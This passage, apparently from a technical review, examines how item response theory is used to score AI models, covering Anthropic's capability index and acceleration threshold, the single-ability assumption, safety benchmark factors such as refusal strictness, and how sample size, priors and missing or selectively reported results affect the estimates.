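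Such a spread is unsurprising when the later line is based on two or three AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview. If the earlier trend were 15 points a year, a model released two months later should score 2.5 points higher. An error of 2.5 points in the new score could therefore double the later slope or reduce it to zero. Errors of this size are quite possible, since Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8.

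The true uncertainty is probably larger still. Anthropic calculated the intervals from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. A simple average varies only half as much across such samples as it would across entirely new sets of benchmarks. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few helped determine its position on the scale. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower the result.

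Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upwards but concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It gave four reasons why the bend did not show that AI had doubled the pace:

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from AI.
- The bend reflected work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier AI models.
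- Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if that gain were roughly ten times larger.
- Early reports of major discoveries by the AI model turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind.

The first of these does not use the slope ratio. It is the most direct evidence but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the research secret. The company said a different factor mattered most in its decision. Its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier AI model.

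The index had a more definite role in the June system card for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this as evidence against a continuing acceleration, and listed it first among three reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval runs from 157.3 to 165.4 and overlaps most of the interval for Mythos Preview. Two quite different rates of progress would fit both scores. Daily use was again the most important factor for the other part of the threshold, the replacement of research staff.

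Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July and later about Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 162.0. By then, recent AI models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's task-based tests of AI research, and the company no longer ran those tests. That left only two measures of whether progress was accelerating, the index and internal figures that Anthropic had largely withheld. The 95% interval for the newest AI model had also widened to almost 11 points (158.2 to 169.0).

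## Is there a single ability behind the scores?

A capability index gives each AI model one number, which makes sense only if one number can account for the model's results on very different tasks. The item response models behind such an index also assume local independence and invariance. None of these three assumptions holds exactly for AI models, so it matters how far each one fails and which conclusions that affects.

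### What each assumption requires

Unidimensionality is the assumption that a single ability accounts for all the systematic differences in which items AI models pass. Under this assumption, an AI model with higher ability than another has a better chance of passing each item. The assumption fails if one AI model is better at mathematics and the other at reading images, because no single ranking of the two is right for both kinds of item. Every task draws on several skills to some extent, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider the assumption sufficiently met when one factor dominates.

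Local independence fails when results on some items stay related after allowing for ability. Suppose a software benchmark has 100 tasks, ten from each of ten code bases. An AI model that works out how to run one code base will probably do better than its ability predicts on all ten tasks that use it. If results on any two tasks from the same code base have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability, the variance of the average score is 3.7 times (1 + 9 × 0.3) what it would be if the tasks were independent. The 100 tasks then provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones.

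Invariance means that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of AI models. A developer could break it by training its AI models on one type of puzzle. Suppose such a puzzle has a difficulty of 0 for that developer's models and 1 for all others. If two AI models both have an ability of 0.5, the developer's model would pass 62% of the time and the other developer's model 38%. A test with many of these puzzles would overrate the first developer's models. An advantage that is equally large on every item does not violate invariance, because it appears in the statistical model as higher ability.

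### How to test the assumptions

To test for a single ability, an analyst can calculate the correlations between all pairs of items and find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Parallel analysis compares these with eigenvalues from random data of the same size. If there is only one ability, only the largest eigenvalue should exceed its random counterpart. A more direct test is to fit models with one, two or more abilities to part of the results and compare how well they predict the rest. The models are compared on the remaining results because adding an ability nearly always improves the fit to the results used for fitting.

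To test local independence, the analyst subtracts the result expected from the fit from the actual result for each AI model and item, then checks whether the remainders for any two items still correlate. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, ran such a test on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for over 4,000 AI models. They tried six structures of abilities, and under every one, some pairs of items were still more closely related than the structure could explain.

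The standard test of invariance looks for differential item functioning, a difference between groups on an item after matching for ability. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts AI models into ability bands and compares the groups within each band. Suppose eight of ten AI models from one developer in a band pass an item, but only four of ten from another developer do. The odds of passing are 4 to 1 in the first group and 2 to 3 in the second, so the odds ratio is 6. The method combines these ratios across the bands and flags the item if the result is too far from 1 to be due to chance.

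Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this method to HarmBench, a set of prompts that request harmful content, where a refusal counts as a pass. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 prompts. To set the cutoff, they simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer made no difference. Thirteen prompts exceeded the cutoff. HarmBench has three kinds of prompt: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. When they estimated a separate ability for each kind and matched the models on those abilities, only one prompt exceeded the cutoff.

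This suggests that the developers' models differ in which kinds of request they refuse, and that a single refusal score hid the difference. But each narrower ability is estimated from the same prompts being tested, so it can mask a real difference between developers. With only 11 Anthropic models spread over three bands, the method would also miss many moderate differences.

Analysts can't always match AI models on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) considers benchmarks that exist in several languages. A model's overall performance depends on the language, so it is unclear which ability to match on. The paper instead checks whether the items keep the same order of difficulty and discrimination in every language.

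### The case for one ability

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. If separate skills drove the scores, the gap would probably be larger.

Part of the correlation comes from the choice of AI models, as Epoch AI points out. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Suppose that the score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of general progress and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. If the models span many years and general progress has a variance of 4, the correlation between the scores is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among recent models, where the variance of general progress might be 0.5, the correlation is only 0.33. A single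 ability may therefore explain the history of AI well but explain the differences between this year's best models poorly.

A single ability behind the scores could come from shared training. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, note that large language models all begin by learning to predict internet text. They hypothesise that this shared objective dominates performance on most benchmarks, even though later training differs between developers. People have no such common training, so a single ability might describe AI models better than it describes people.

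Finally, single-ability models predict results well. The table lists the six structures that *AI Cartography* compares. RMSEA measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the observed ones, and values below about 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. AUC is the probability that the fitted model gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

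| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| One ability for all six benchmarks | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One ability per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One ability per benchmark, each partly determined by a general ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated specific one per benchmark (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
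| The same, with correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A model with one ability reaches an AUC of 0.90, and adding six specific abilities raises it only to 0.95. The most flexible structure, in the last row, reproduces the correlations best but predicts much worse than the simple one, which is a sign of overfitting. Flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a close fit is weak evidence for any particular set of abilities.

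### Several abilities and the choice of axes

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model several abilities. With two, the usual form is

log-odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

where a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the item draws on each ability, and d is how easy it is. In this form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. If a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and d is −2, AI models with abilities of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have a 50% chance. This is a questionable assumption for tasks that need both skills at once, such as finding a flaw in a program and then writing code to exploit it.

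The axes used to describe the abilities are also not unique. Suppose θ₁ is mathematics and θ₂ is programming, and an AI model has abilities of 2 and 1. An item with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5 adds 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 to the log-odds. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for the overall level, (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2, and one for the lean towards mathematics, (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2. The AI model's abilities become 2.12 and 0.71, and the item's values become 1.06 and 0.35, but the sum of their products is still 2.5. The rotation preserves this sum for every AI model and every item, so no prediction changes.

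The results therefore can't show whether AI models have two separate skills or a general ability plus a relative strength in one area. The analyst has to settle this by convention or with outside knowledge. In principal component analysis, for example, the first axis is the one that captures the most variation. Whenever all the benchmarks correlate positively, this axis gives every benchmark a positive weight and looks like a general ability, whatever caused the correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst fixes the axes by specifying in advance which items draw on which ability.

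### Evidence from safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are a hard test of the idea that a single ability explains the scores, because they cover behaviours as different as refusing dangerous requests and telling the truth. In the largest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks, with one answer per item. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so each AI model received eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with a valid score on every item they kept. This analysis describes each of the eight abilities as a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus a part specific to the benchmark.

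One factor explained 47% of the variance between AI models and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three and named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless requests that look harmful), in the opposite direction |
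| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

AI models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. An AI model can therefore raise its score on several safety benchmarks by refusing more of everything, but this lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard.

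These negative correlations are strong evidence against averaging the benchmarks into one safety score, but they are compatible with a single dimension. An AI model's position on a scale from permissive to strict could produce all of them, with OR-Bench-Hard scored in the opposite direction. The near-zero correlation (0.01) between truthfulness and refusal strictness is better evidence for a second dimension.

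The third factor is less secure. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional models directly to the items, the log-likelihood of AI models left out of the fit rose by 14,718 with a second ability, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. However, the model with two abilities scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The contextual-harm factor also depends on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only benchmarks in the study that detect refusals by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern and say that further evidence would be needed to validate them.

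Even one benchmark can combine different behaviours. Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the HarmBench results from 81 AI models and tested how well statistical models predicted them. The best model with a single ability gave the actual results a typical probability of 72%, while a model with one ability for each of the three kinds of prompt gave them 77%. Results on requests for copyrighted text followed a different pattern from the rest, probably because reproducing a song depends on whether the AI model has memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, the advantage of separate abilities shrank to about one percentage point, so a single refusal ability may be enough to predict results on the remaining prompts.

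### Evidence from broader collections

For *BenchMIRT* (2026), the non-profit research institute Ai2 analysed safety and reasoning benchmarks together. It fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 AI models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis produced two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, which reappeared when Ai2 repeated it.

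The clearest split in the data is between what AI models can do and what they are willing to do. The six reasoning benchmarks had correlations of between 0.67 and 0.97 with the reasoning dimension. BBQ, a test for social stereotypes that Ai2 had classed under safety, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety, so a low score may reflect an AI model's reasoning more than its prejudices. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system, and gives a higher score for lacking it. Its correlation with reasoning was −0.89. This supports using a general ability in a risk model, because dangerous knowledge seems to grow with general reasoning.

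The fitted model correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each AI model's average on the benchmark. However, the average was slightly better at ranking AI models by their performance on randomly chosen held-out items. Ai2 warns that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks in the analysis. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, so it is unsurprising that a safety dimension appeared.

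Scores on capability benchmarks alone depart less from a single dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind its index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives similar positive weights to most benchmarks. The second is barely larger than random data would produce. It combines strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and some advanced mathematics. The five AI models with the highest values are all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The analysis filled in missing scores with those of similar AI models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it is.

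A single ability is more clearly inadequate to explain the scores when people take the same tests. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking of people and AI models can fit both tests. Researchers who added human test-takers to a version of the Epoch index in 2026 therefore modeled four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. By their estimates, the best AI models had surpassed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on abstract puzzles.

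The four-ability index predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability index did. But only 6% of the cells in its matrix had results, and repeated fits produced different axes, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The data support more than one dimension, but the four in this index also depend on the researchers' assumptions.

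### Dimensions that aren't skills

Some of the extra variation reflects how AI models answer rather than what they can do. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 AI models on 5,761 reasoning questions. They added one term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − distance

The fit places every AI model and item on a two-dimensional map, and an AI model does better on items closer to it. As with abilities, rotating the map doesn't change the predictions.

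Two AI models whose totals differed by only seven correct answers had opposite strengths, one in ordering adjectives and the other in logical deduction. Other patterns had nothing to do with subject matter. The 250 questions about following directions split into two clusters by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". Some AI models evidently favoured one answer, which helped them on half the questions and hurt them on the rest.

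In a separate experiment with 18 AI models, items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D than when it compared the full text of the options. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the scoring method. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such preferences contributed to each AI model's score and recalculated the ranking without that contribution. Two AI models that had differed by 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.

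### Are AI models independent examinees?

Most of these analyses treat AI models as independent draws from a population, but many models are closely related. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. In the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

AI models built from the same base model share weaknesses, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated models, and intervals that ignore this are too narrow. Related models can also create spurious dimensions in a factor analysis. If a popular base model is bad at legal questions, its dozens of descendants will be too, and the analysis may show a separate legal ability that only reflects one family's weakness.

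*AI Cartography* estimates that differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43% of the variation in leaderboard scores, the contributor who submitted the AI model for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4% and its type of deployment or tuning for 2%. The contributor probably matters because contributors differ in training data and methods, which the leaderboard doesn't record. The researchers therefore included a random effect for each contributor when they estimated how ability depends on model size, so that similar entries from one contributor would not count as independent examinees.

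Another remedy is to remove close relatives before the analysis. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 AI models, selected so that no two had pass/fail results that correlated at 0.8 or more. This method is easy but imprecise, because two unrelated AI models will also pass and fail many of the same items if some items are much harder than others. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that compare the internals of two AI models to see whether they share an origin. In a trial with 21 AI models from six known families, the tests reliably separated related from unrelated pairs. But they need access to the internals, so they can't be used on most of the strongest AI models.

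### What does θ mean?

Because the two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination, it can assign different abilities to two AI models with the same score on the same items. Suppose a test has ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with 0.5. AI model X passes four of the high-discrimination items and one of the others, while Y passes one of the high-discrimination items and four of the others. Both score 50%. The Rasch model gives both an ability of 0, but the two-parameter model gives X 0.45 and Y −0.45.

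An item has high discrimination if AI models that pass it also tend to pass the other items, so the two-parameter model gives most weight to whatever most items have in common. This is reasonable if the rest is noise. But if a few items test a dangerous skill that has little to do with what the other items test, they will have low discrimination and hardly affect the ability estimate.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation relies on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. An average score defines capability as the expected share of correct answers. Item response theory defines it as a hidden quantity that makes success more likely, and cognitive diagnosis defines it as a set of skills that an AI model has or lacks. Jo and Wilson applied several such theories to seven AI models. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on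 the task with easier questions. In another comparison, estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher under a theory in which some errors could be attributed to poor world knowledge.

Ranking AI models by general ability instead of the published average makes the most difference at the top. When *AI Cartography* re-ranked models this way, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

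Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. They also describe an opposing view, that a benchmark needs only to predict what happens in use. On that view, θ is a convenient summary whose meaning doesn't matter if the predictions are right. This is defensible for tasks like those already tested, where an evaluator can check the predictions. For a dangerous task that nobody can safely run, the evaluator needs some reason to expect the same ability to matter there.

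A good statistical fit isn't enough reason to believe that a single ability lies behind the scores. Stewart and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a model that improves gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

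In the deep world, an untested skill should improve along with the index, but in the contingent world it may stay where it is until a developer trains for it. Epoch AI suggests testing AI models on unusual tasks they are unlikely to have met in training and checking whether the results follow general capability. A controlled experiment would be more conclusive. If researchers trained an AI model only on programming and its scores in unrelated subjects rose as much as its higher θ predicted, this would be evidence of a common cause. Leaderboard data can't provide such evidence because developers change the training data, the size of the AI model and the training method together.

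## How much data do the estimates need, and how well do they predict?

An item response model needs results on many items to estimate an AI model's ability precisely, and results from many AI models to estimate an item's difficulty and discrimination precisely. AI evaluations usually have plenty of items but few AI models, so their ability estimates are precise and their item estimates are rough. This has little effect on rankings and predicted average scores, because errors about single items tend to cancel out. The shortage of AI models matters more when an evaluator picks a few items for a short test or decides that an item is faulty.

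### Few AI models, many items

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) describes WILD, a data set of 65 AI models' answers to 109,564 items. WILD has far more items than test-takers, whereas a school examination may have thousands of pupils answering fifty questions.

In the Rasch model, if n AI models whose ability matches an item's difficulty each attempt it once, the estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 2/√n. This is 0.58 with 12 AI models, 0.25 with 65 and 0.1 with 400. The same formula applies to an ability estimated from n items, so a 500-item benchmark can give a far more precise estimate of an AI model's ability than 65 AI models can give of an item's difficulty. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The median standard error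 of an agent's ability was 0.14, and the reliability was 0.99.

Errors in the item difficulties hardly affect abilities estimated from many items. If each of 500 difficulties is off by 0.5 in a random direction, their average is off by only about 0.02, and this shifts the estimated ability of every AI model tested on those items by nearly the same amount.

### Items that split the AI models perfectly

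Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and with few AI models a finite estimate may not exist. Suppose four AI models with abilities of −2, −1, 1 and 2 attempt an item of difficulty 0. The two weaker ones fail and the two stronger ones pass. The probability of these results is 41% if the item's discrimination is 1, 75% if it is 2, 98.7% if it is 5 and 99.99% if it is 10. Each increase fits the results better because it brings the curve closer to a sudden step from certain failure to certain success, so no finite discrimination fits best. The difficulty is uncertain too, because any value between −1 and 1 fits equally well when the step is steep enough.

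In a small group of AI models, an item often splits the group perfectly, meaning that all the models above some ability level pass and all those below it fail. For twelve models with abilities spaced evenly from −2.75 to 2.75 and an item of difficulty 0, the chance of a perfect split is 16% if the item's true discrimination is 1, and 51% if it is 2. With ten models at each of the twelve levels, a perfect split would almost never happen.

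### What priors can repair

A prior distribution makes extreme discriminations improbable, so the estimate stays finite. In the example with four AI models, an analyst might assume that the logarithm of discrimination is normally distributed around 0. The most probable discrimination is then about 1.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, and about 1.9 if it is 1. Both values are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the prior.

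In a study of safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help. They randomly split their AI models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. Then they took the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. Without priors, only 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, because the first-half estimates were too high. With priors on discrimination and on how easy each item is, 68% and 76% remained.

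That is a large improvement, but the remaining error matters for short tests. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so the items selected on AdvBench would provide only 46% (0.68²) of the expected information about an AI model whose ability matches their difficulty.

A prior on discrimination alone may not be enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a two-parameter fit to 15 AI models, although it gives the usual recommendation as 200 or more respondents. A penalty kept the discriminations moderate, but the abilities spread out from −15.9 to 11.1, and the fit never converged. Stretching the ability scale effectively makes the curves steeper, just as higher discriminations would. Even this failed fit ranked the AI models almost as the paper's main analysis did (rank correlation 0.986), so a plausible ranking is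 no evidence that the item estimates are sound.

Some checks are too lenient to detect the problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates item difficulties from 12 AI models, then repeats the fit with each AI model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones, and the paper concludes that 12 AI models are enough. But each new fit reuses the results of 11 of the 12 AI models. Even if every result were a coin flip and all items were equally difficult, item pass rates among 11 of the AI models would have a correlation of 0.96 with those among all 12. The split-half test is more demanding because the two halves have no AI models in common.

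### Simulating one's own evaluation

In simulated data the true values are known, so an analyst can measure the errors directly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language benchmarks. They generated results under three item response models and compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood, sampling from the posterior distribution, variational inference and a neural network.

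No tool was reliable in every setting. The classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Those that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates, and sometimes unreliable rankings, when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions are common in AI evaluations. So although a poor fit still gave a sensible ranking in some cases, it can't be relied on to do so.

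No single number of AI models is enough for every purpose. Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 give poor item estimates, and follows their advice to simulate from one's own fitted model:

1. Fit the statistical model to the real results and treat the estimates as true values.
2. Generate new results from them, with the same number of AI models and items and the same empty cells.
3. Fit the statistical model again and compare the new estimates with the values from the first step.

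The errors in the third step show how accurate estimates from a data set of that size and shape can be if the statistical model is correct, but they can't test whether it is.

Bulut simulated 160 small leaderboards, each with 15 AI models, 6 scaffolds and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated abilities of the tested agents correlated with the true ones at 0.99, and the estimated task difficulties at 0.96. Predictions for untested pairs of AI model and scaffold were less dependable. The predicted pass rate was off by about 5 percentage points when pairs differed little from what their AI model and scaffold implied (a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds), and by 14 or 15 points when they differed more (a standard deviation of 1). Testing more of the pairs reduced these errors, but adding tasks hardly helped. The 95% intervals contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time, because six scaffolds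 are too few to estimate how uncertain the scaffold effects are.

### Using answer probabilities

When few AI models are available, an evaluator can try to learn more from each one. Many models assign a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question before choosing, and recording a probability of 0.73 for the correct option preserves information that recording only a pass would lose. In other settings, the evaluator can run the model on the same task many times and record the success rate.

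Under the Rasch model, if an evaluator knows one AI model's exact chance of success on each of two items, the gap in log-odds gives the difference in difficulty, as C's scores did in the puzzle. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with right-or-wrong answers in simulations with between 2 and 128 AI models and 100 questions. Two AI models were enough to recover the Rasch difficulties almost perfectly from probabilities with very little noise, while at least 64 were needed to reach comparable accuracy from right-or-wrong answers.

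This comparison overstates how useful the probabilities are, because the simulated AI models had no particular strengths or weaknesses. A real AI model may have a 27% chance on an item because its training data lacked the topic. Measuring the 27% more precisely doesn't show whether the item is hard for other AI models. Takayama and Shimizu make the same point about repeated attempts, which reduce the noise in one AI model's results but don't add another respondent.

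The advantage of exact probabilities may be far smaller than in the simulation, though still useful. Suppose particular strengths vary with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A difficulty estimated from two AI models then has an error of about 0.7, even if the probabilities are exact. Using a single pass or fail instead of an exact probability raises the variance for each AI model from 1 to about 5, if the AI model is at the item's level. By this rough calculation, an exact probability is worth about five single answers.

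Many developers do not release answer probabilities, and AI models that reason before answering have no simple probability to record. Takayama and Shimizu therefore propose fitting probabilities and right-or-wrong scores together. An AI model can contribute either or both, and the fit assumes that the two have the same expected value. In their simulations, adding AI models with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number with right-or-wrong scores. Adding noisy right-or-wrong scores to a precise set of probabilities sometimes made the estimates worse, because the method weighted every observation equally.

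The assumption of equal expected values is doubtful in practice. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on the knowledge test MMLU from two leaderboards, one supplying probabilities and the other right and wrong answers, and the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two evaluation procedures. Before merging two sources, an analyst should check for such shifts on the AI models that appear in both.

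### Missing results and selective reporting

How much an empty cell harms the estimates depends on why it is empty. If an evaluator ran out of money and tested only a random selection of items, the estimates are less precise but no more biased.

Gaps may instead depend on results that are in the table. For example, an evaluator might give a hard set only to AI models that passed half of an easy one. Raw averages then become misleading, but an item response model can correct for the gaps. The probability of the whole table is

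P(results and gaps) = P(results, given abilities and difficulties) × P(gaps, given the recorded results)

The last factor contains no abilities or difficulties, so leaving it out doesn't change which values fit best. Adaptive tests rely on this too, since earlier answers determine which items the AI model skips. The correction depends on the statistical model being right about how ability on the easy set carries over to the hard one.

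Kang tested this correction by simulating ten systems on ten items, with up to 70% of the results missing and item difficulties spread over as much as 5 units. When results were missing at random, the rank correlation between raw averages and true ability fell as low as 0.77. When weak systems took mainly easy items and strong systems mainly hard ones, it fell as low as 0.24. The two-parameter model's ability estimates had a rank correlation with true ability of at least 0.993 throughout.

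These results come from favourable conditions, and an item response model may do much worse on a real leaderboard. As with the simulated security products, Kang fitted the same statistical model that had generated the data. Each system made 100 attempts at each item it took, whereas an agent evaluation often allows one. Every system had results on at least two items, and every item had results from at least three systems.

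Selective reporting is a harder problem, because whether a score is missing depends on the score itself. Developers might test their AI models on many benchmarks but publish only the scores that are better than expected. If an AI model's performance varies around its expected level with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the published half of its scores will be 0.4 too high on average. Adding more benchmarks narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't reduce this bias.

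If all developers are equally selective, the ranking stays correct, but the benchmarks look easier than they are. The fit then predicts the unpublished scores from published scores that are 0.4 too high, while the unpublished scores are 0.4 lower than expected, so its predictions are 0.8 too high. Where it predicts a 50% success rate, the true average is about 31%. Hiding some published scores and predicting them would not reveal the error, because those scores were selected in the same way.

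No method can correct for selective publication from the published scores alone. An analyst could add equations for how developers decide what to publish, but the results would depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. A safer approach is for an independent evaluator to run a random sample of the missing combinations of AI model and test, then compare the results with the predictions. The same problem can arise when an evaluator skips a hard test because the AI model seems certain to fail. The statistical model can allow for that gap if the expectation comes from results in the table, but not if it comes from a private trial run.

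Missing results can also be recorded as failures. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard counts a task as unsolved if the agent never attempted it. Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported success rate of 69.6%, although its published task results marked every task as a failure. Fitting a statistical model to those results would have made a strong AI model look like the weakest on the leaderboard.

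Even without bias, missing combinations of AI models and scaffolds limit what can be estimated from the data. Of the 111 AI models in Bulut's cleaned data, 93 appeared with only one scaffold. Across all 166 runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variance in ability. In the subset of 35 runs where every AI model appeared with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two AI models, the estimate was 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The 38% estimate depends heavily on how the prior splits the effect between an AI model and its scaffold when the two never appear apart.

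### Predicting results that were left out

A statistical model that describes old results well may still predict new ones badly, so the better test is to hide some results and see how well the model predicts them. Krumdick and colleagues did this with WILD, in which every AI model took every item. They repeatedly set aside ten AI models and fitted an item response model with several abilities to the other 55. For each of the ten, they selected 16 items one at a time and used the AI model's results on them to predict its pass rate on 112 tasks. None of the 16 items came from those tasks.

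The predictions were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points with 16 items and less than 6 with 128. Part of this error comes from chance variation in the hidden results. Each task's pass rate came from 128 items, so if a task's true rate were 50%, a prediction of exactly 50% would still miss the measured rate by about 3.5 points on average.

The best method depended on the number of items. When all AI models were tested on the same fixed set of items, an item response model with a single ability and well-chosen items did about as well as one with several abilities, until the set reached 32 items. At 1,024 items, ridge regression overtook both. This simpler method learns how results on the chosen items predict the pass rate for each task separately, and it penalises large weights. Item response models are therefore most useful when an evaluator can run only a few items.

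The researchers also reduced token use by dividing the information expected from each item by the average number of tokens that AI models had used on it. Getting within 7 points then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. With items chosen at random, it took almost 400,000. Choosing just the items that used the fewest tokens did not work well.

These figures apply to new AI models on tasks that other models have already attempted. The procedure estimated the difficulty of each item from the results of the 55 other AI models, which had taken every item in the 112 tasks, so it could not have predicted results on a task that no AI model had attempted. The ten AI models were also chosen at random, not because they were the newest or strongest. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary analysis suggests that the method works for them too. An average error of 7 points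 is acceptable for a task with a 50% success rate but far too large for one with a 3% rate.

Simple methods leave less room for improvement on agent evaluations. Bulut held out a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified runs at a time and predicted their pass rates. For 36 of the held-out runs, the remaining data included other runs with the same AI model and other runs with the same scaffold, but none with both.

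| Prediction | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Crossed random-effects model | 7.4 |
| Average of the AI model's other runs | 7.2 |
| AI model's average plus scaffold's average, minus the overall average | 13.7 |

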